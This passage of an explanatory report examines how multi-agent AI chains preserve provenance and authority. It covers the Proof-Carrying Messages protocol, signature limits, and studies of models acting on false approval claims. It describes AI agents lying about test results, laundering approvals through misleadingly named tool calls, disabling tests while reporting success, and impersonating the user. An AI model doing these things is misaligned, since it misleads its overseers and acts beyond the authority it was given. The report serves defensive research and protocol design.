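1. It was valid JSON, a structured text format, and contained a claim.
2. It gave the same support status that the agent had received.
3. It named the same source.
4. It kept the same evidence.
5. Its history and its count of transmissions were right for that stage.

When one model handled all five stages, between 84.3 and 93.6 percent of outputs passed at each stage. In the mixed chain, the rates were 100, 100, 99.7, 64.6 and 99.9 percent. Cao and Dou compared each output with the record supplied to that agent, so each rate applies to one stage, not to the chain so far. The final 99.9 percent therefore doesn't mean that the last model, Granite, repaired what the fourth, Mistral, had damaged.

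A rate per stage makes a chain look safer than it is. If each of five agents preserves 95 percent of records, and their failures are independent, the share that survives all five stages is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

About 23 percent of claims would lose part of their provenance along the way, rising to about 40 percent after ten stages.

The same calculation with the measured rates gives about 60 percent for the same-model chains and 64 percent for the mixed one. This assumes that failures at different stages are independent, which they may not be, since a claim with complicated evidence could cause failures at several stages. Without that assumption, the same-model figure could be anywhere from 52 to 84 percent. The mixed figure hardly changes, because nearly all the failures happened at Mistral's stage. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests a complete chain of provenance,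 so there is little to compare these estimates with.

A harness could avoid much of this loss by storing the record and letting the agents handle only the claim. But it would still matter who wrote the record. If the travel agent enters "airline website" as the source of a forum rumour, every later agent can preserve that false entry and still pass all five checks.

### What a signature proves

A program signs a message by combining the message's exact contents with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. The booking agent could therefore tell if another program had posed as the travel agent or changed 500 dollars to 550 on the way. But as Ghosh (2026) writes in *PCM*, "A lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie," so the signature would not show whether the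 traveller had approved either amount.

A2A lets a developer sign an agent's card, the file that describes the agent and gives its address, but has no place for signatures on messages. The card's signature helps against shadowing, an attack in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, stresses that the signature protects the card's integrity but doesn't establish identity. The client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

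A signature is much more useful if the sending agent can't make it. If the traveller's phone signed an approval with a key the travel agent couldn't use, the booking agent could check the approval without trusting the travel agent. Some payment protocols use signed mandates of this kind, which record who authorised a purchase, within what limits and until when. A mandate only proves permission, so it can't show whether a fare search returned a seat at 462 dollars.

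### Records the agent cannot write

Ghosh extends the same idea from permissions to tool use. In his protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), the evidence for a claim comes from a signing service outside the agent's control. For the Lisbon purchase, it would work like this:

1. The travel agent proposes the purchase. The proposal goes to the signing service, which applies a policy and asks the traveller for approval if the policy requires it.
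2. The service records the proposal and the traveller's answer in a log that the agent can't write to. It also records tool results. If a separate trusted program ran the tool, that program reports the result itself. If the agent ran the tool, the service marks the result as the agent's own report.
3. The travel agent writes a message to the booking agent. It states its claims in a fixed format and attaches the log records that support each one.
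4. The service adds the time and a number that it uses only once, then signs the message on behalf of that agent's session. It doesn't check whether the claims are true.
5. The booking agent checks the signature and the records against public keys it already has, without contacting the service.

The log is designed so that nobody can alter it without being detected. The service computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each record, combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and signs that one. Changing any record would change the final hash. To prove that a record is in a log of *n* records, the agent only has to supply about log₂ *n* other hashes, or 20 for a log of a million.

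The booking agent gives each claim one of three results. A claim is "proven" if a record written by someone other than the sender establishes it, "unproven" if there is no evidence or only the sender's own report, and "failed" if the evidence is invalid or doesn't show what the sender claims. The booking agent rejects the whole message if any claim fails, but treats an unproven claim as only the sender's word. The made-up quotation "Bypass limit for deletes please" had no approval record, so it could not have counted as proven under these rules.

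Approvals need extra care because agents choose the names of their own tool calls. In one of Ghosh's examples, an agent names a harmless request to read a file "refund-81-approved", gets a person to approve it, and then presents the approval as permission for a refund. PCM therefore requires three linked records: the person's answer, the question they answered and the original call. The receiver can also check that the approved call matches the current request.

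Even with that check, an approval for one purchase also matches a second, identical purchase, so a developer who wants an approval to work only once has to include a unique number in the request. The person can instead grant a limited permission in advance, such as refunds of up to 200 dollars on one order. An agent may pass on a narrower version of that permission if the person allowed it to, but never a wider one.

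### Which lies got through

To test PCM, Ghosh produced 926 messages from real software tests, web requests, file writes and approvals. Of these, 712 contained a lie, such as a claim that a failed test had passed or evidence taken from another agent's session. PCM rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10 (1.4 percent).

All ten cited something that had been true but no longer was. In five, the sender cited a passing test run, although the same tests had since failed after a change to the code. In the other five, the sender cited a version of a file that it had since overwritten. A receiver can reduce this risk by refusing old evidence. Ghosh has also designed a later version in which the sender must include every record since the event it cites.

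PCM missed two of the four targets Ghosh had set in advance. One was to accept no lies. The other was to prove at least 99 percent of honest claims that had independent evidence, but it proved 76 of 78. In the two claims it failed to prove, an agent truthfully said it had reached a website, which had replied that the page didn't exist. The log recorded only a failed request, so PCM rejected both messages. PCM met the other two targets. It never treated an agent's own report as proof, and two separately written checkers agreed on every message.

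An earlier version of the protocol, since repaired, accepted 23 of 687 lies. Six of them used approval of a smaller or different request, such as a 5-dollar refund when the message asked for 50. In seven others, two programs read the same oddly written address differently, and PCM wrongly confirmed that the agent had contacted a computer it had never reached.

Ghosh compared PCM with models of existing protocols, which he built from their specifications without running the real software.

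| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 |
| The signature on the sender's A2A card | 712 |
| The sender's signature on each message, with a check for repeats | 682 |
| Receipts showing that records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Signed payment mandates | 504 |
| Message signatures, log receipts and mandates together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

The log receipts caught forged records but not genuine records cited for false claims, because that protocol doesn't tie a claim to the record that would prove it. The mandates caught most lies about permission but none about tests, websites or files, and adding more signatures doesn't fill these gaps.

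These figures probably overstate how well PCM works. Ghosh designed the protocol, wrote the list of lies and supplied the software that produced the messages. The test shows how well the rules handle the kinds of lies he thought of, not how many false claims would get through in ordinary use.

### Do models respond to credentials?

In PCM, a program checks the evidence. If a language model instead judges a message from a description of its credentials, the outcome depends heavily on the model. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks like deciding whether to pay an expense after reading a claim that someone had approved it. The model could pay, take a safer step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing.

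Each task had one version in which the claim was true and another in which it was false. The model saw the same text in both, so the experiment measured how readily it relied on a claim, not how well it detected lies.

The researchers presented each claim in five ways: unsigned, with official-sounding wording, with a verified sender, with credentials that were out of date or covered something else, and with metadata that gave the sender no authority. The table shows how often three models chose to act on a false claim in two of these conditions.

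| Model | Unsigned claim | Verified sender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 50.0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.3% | 98.3% |

A verified sender couldn't make Claude more cautious, because it never acted on the unsigned claims, and could hardly make Llama more willing, because it nearly always did. Llama did respond to the credentials to some extent, since it acted 51.7 percentage points less often when they were out of date or covered something else.

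Nemotron's result is the hardest to interpret. It seems odd that a model would stop acting once the message identified the sender. Nemotron also acted much less often on true claims, so it had become less likely to act overall, not better at telling true claims from false ones. When the message contained only the irrelevant metadata, it acted on 83.3 percent of false claims. Nemotron may have been reacting to formatting details unrelated to identity.

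In an older experiment by the same group, however, Claude was 33 to 42 points more likely to act on a false claim when the message was signed and also gave the sender authority to approve the action. The increase was similar for true claims. This would make sense if a sender's authority affects Claude more than their name does, but the tasks also differed, so the two experiments can't be compared directly.

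Zhu and colleagues also tested having a tool check every proof of approval before carrying out an action. Given invalid proofs, Nemotron still asked to carry out the action in 52.1 percent of trials and Llama in 54.2 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude. The tool carried out none of these requests. That result was certain because the researchers had programmed it to refuse invalid proofs, but that certainty is a good reason to put the check in the tool.

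The tool couldn't detect a false claim that carried a valid proof. If one signature is enough, one dishonest or compromised signer can authorise a payment on false grounds. If the rule requires two signatures out of three, it takes two such signers. Stricter rules may also block legitimate work. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude went ahead in only 0.8 percent of the cases where the claim was true.

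### Rules for relayed approval

Developers also write rules for relayed approvals. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, covers the booking agent's situation. When an agent relays an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved, not as the approval itself. Authority can't grow as agents delegate work down a chain. Claude should also check important approvals against other information, especially if the action is harmful or irreversible.

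OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default, so a model should treat any instruction in them as information. For example, a tool result containing the words "the traveller approves 550 dollars" doesn't authorise the model to spend the money.

Both sets of rules depend on the model correctly identifying where a message came from. In the code-review case, Fable 5.1 posed as the user, so a subagent that followed the rules could still have obeyed it. Ye and colleagues found that models judge a speaker more by style than by label, which suggests that even correct labels may not be enough.

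A2A avoids some of this difficulty by letting an agent that needs permission pause its task and mark it "authorization required". If another agent gave it the task, that agent can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until it reaches someone who can answer. Ghumare notes that the pause itself doesn't authorise anything, and that an agent must not assume a credential it obtained during one pause covers later messages. Credentials should also travel outside the chain, because otherwise every agent in it could read them.

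### Costs and limits

Checking a PCM message takes about a millisecond. A message with one claim is 4 to 6 kilobytes long, roughly 7 to 13 times its length without proof, and the sender may have to wait about a second for the log to catch up. The larger burden is running the signing service separately from the agents and routing important tool calls through it. The service also becomes a single point of failure, because anyone who steals its key can forge messages, permissions and log entries.

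Carrying proof also reduces privacy. The booking agent would learn who approved the purchase, which tools the travel agent used and when. PCM hides the details of each tool call until the sender chooses to reveal them, but the sender can't take them back. A traveller who sets spending limits might not want every hotel and airline in the chain to keep a signed record of them.

Much of what agents tell each other doesn't fit a format that a program can check. The current version of PCM covers four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a website, and that it wrote a file. "The fare search returned a seat at 462 dollars" is none of these. The travel agent could prove that it had reached the airline's website, but not what the website returned. It could still put a false fare in the free text of its message. If the message made no formal claims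 and the request didn't require any, the booking agent could accept it in full.

A developer could add a claim type for fares. It would be much harder to add one for a paraphrase such as "the subagent doubted the rumour", though an agent could attach the subagent's original signed statement.

A genuine record can also mislead. An agent that can edit a test program's settings might make it run no tests and still report success, and the log would correctly show that the command had succeeded. Ghosh therefore advises receivers to accept only test commands they chose themselves. A genuine record may also quote a page that is wrong. A signed copy of an airline's mistaken sale notice proves only that the travel agent quoted the notice accurately.
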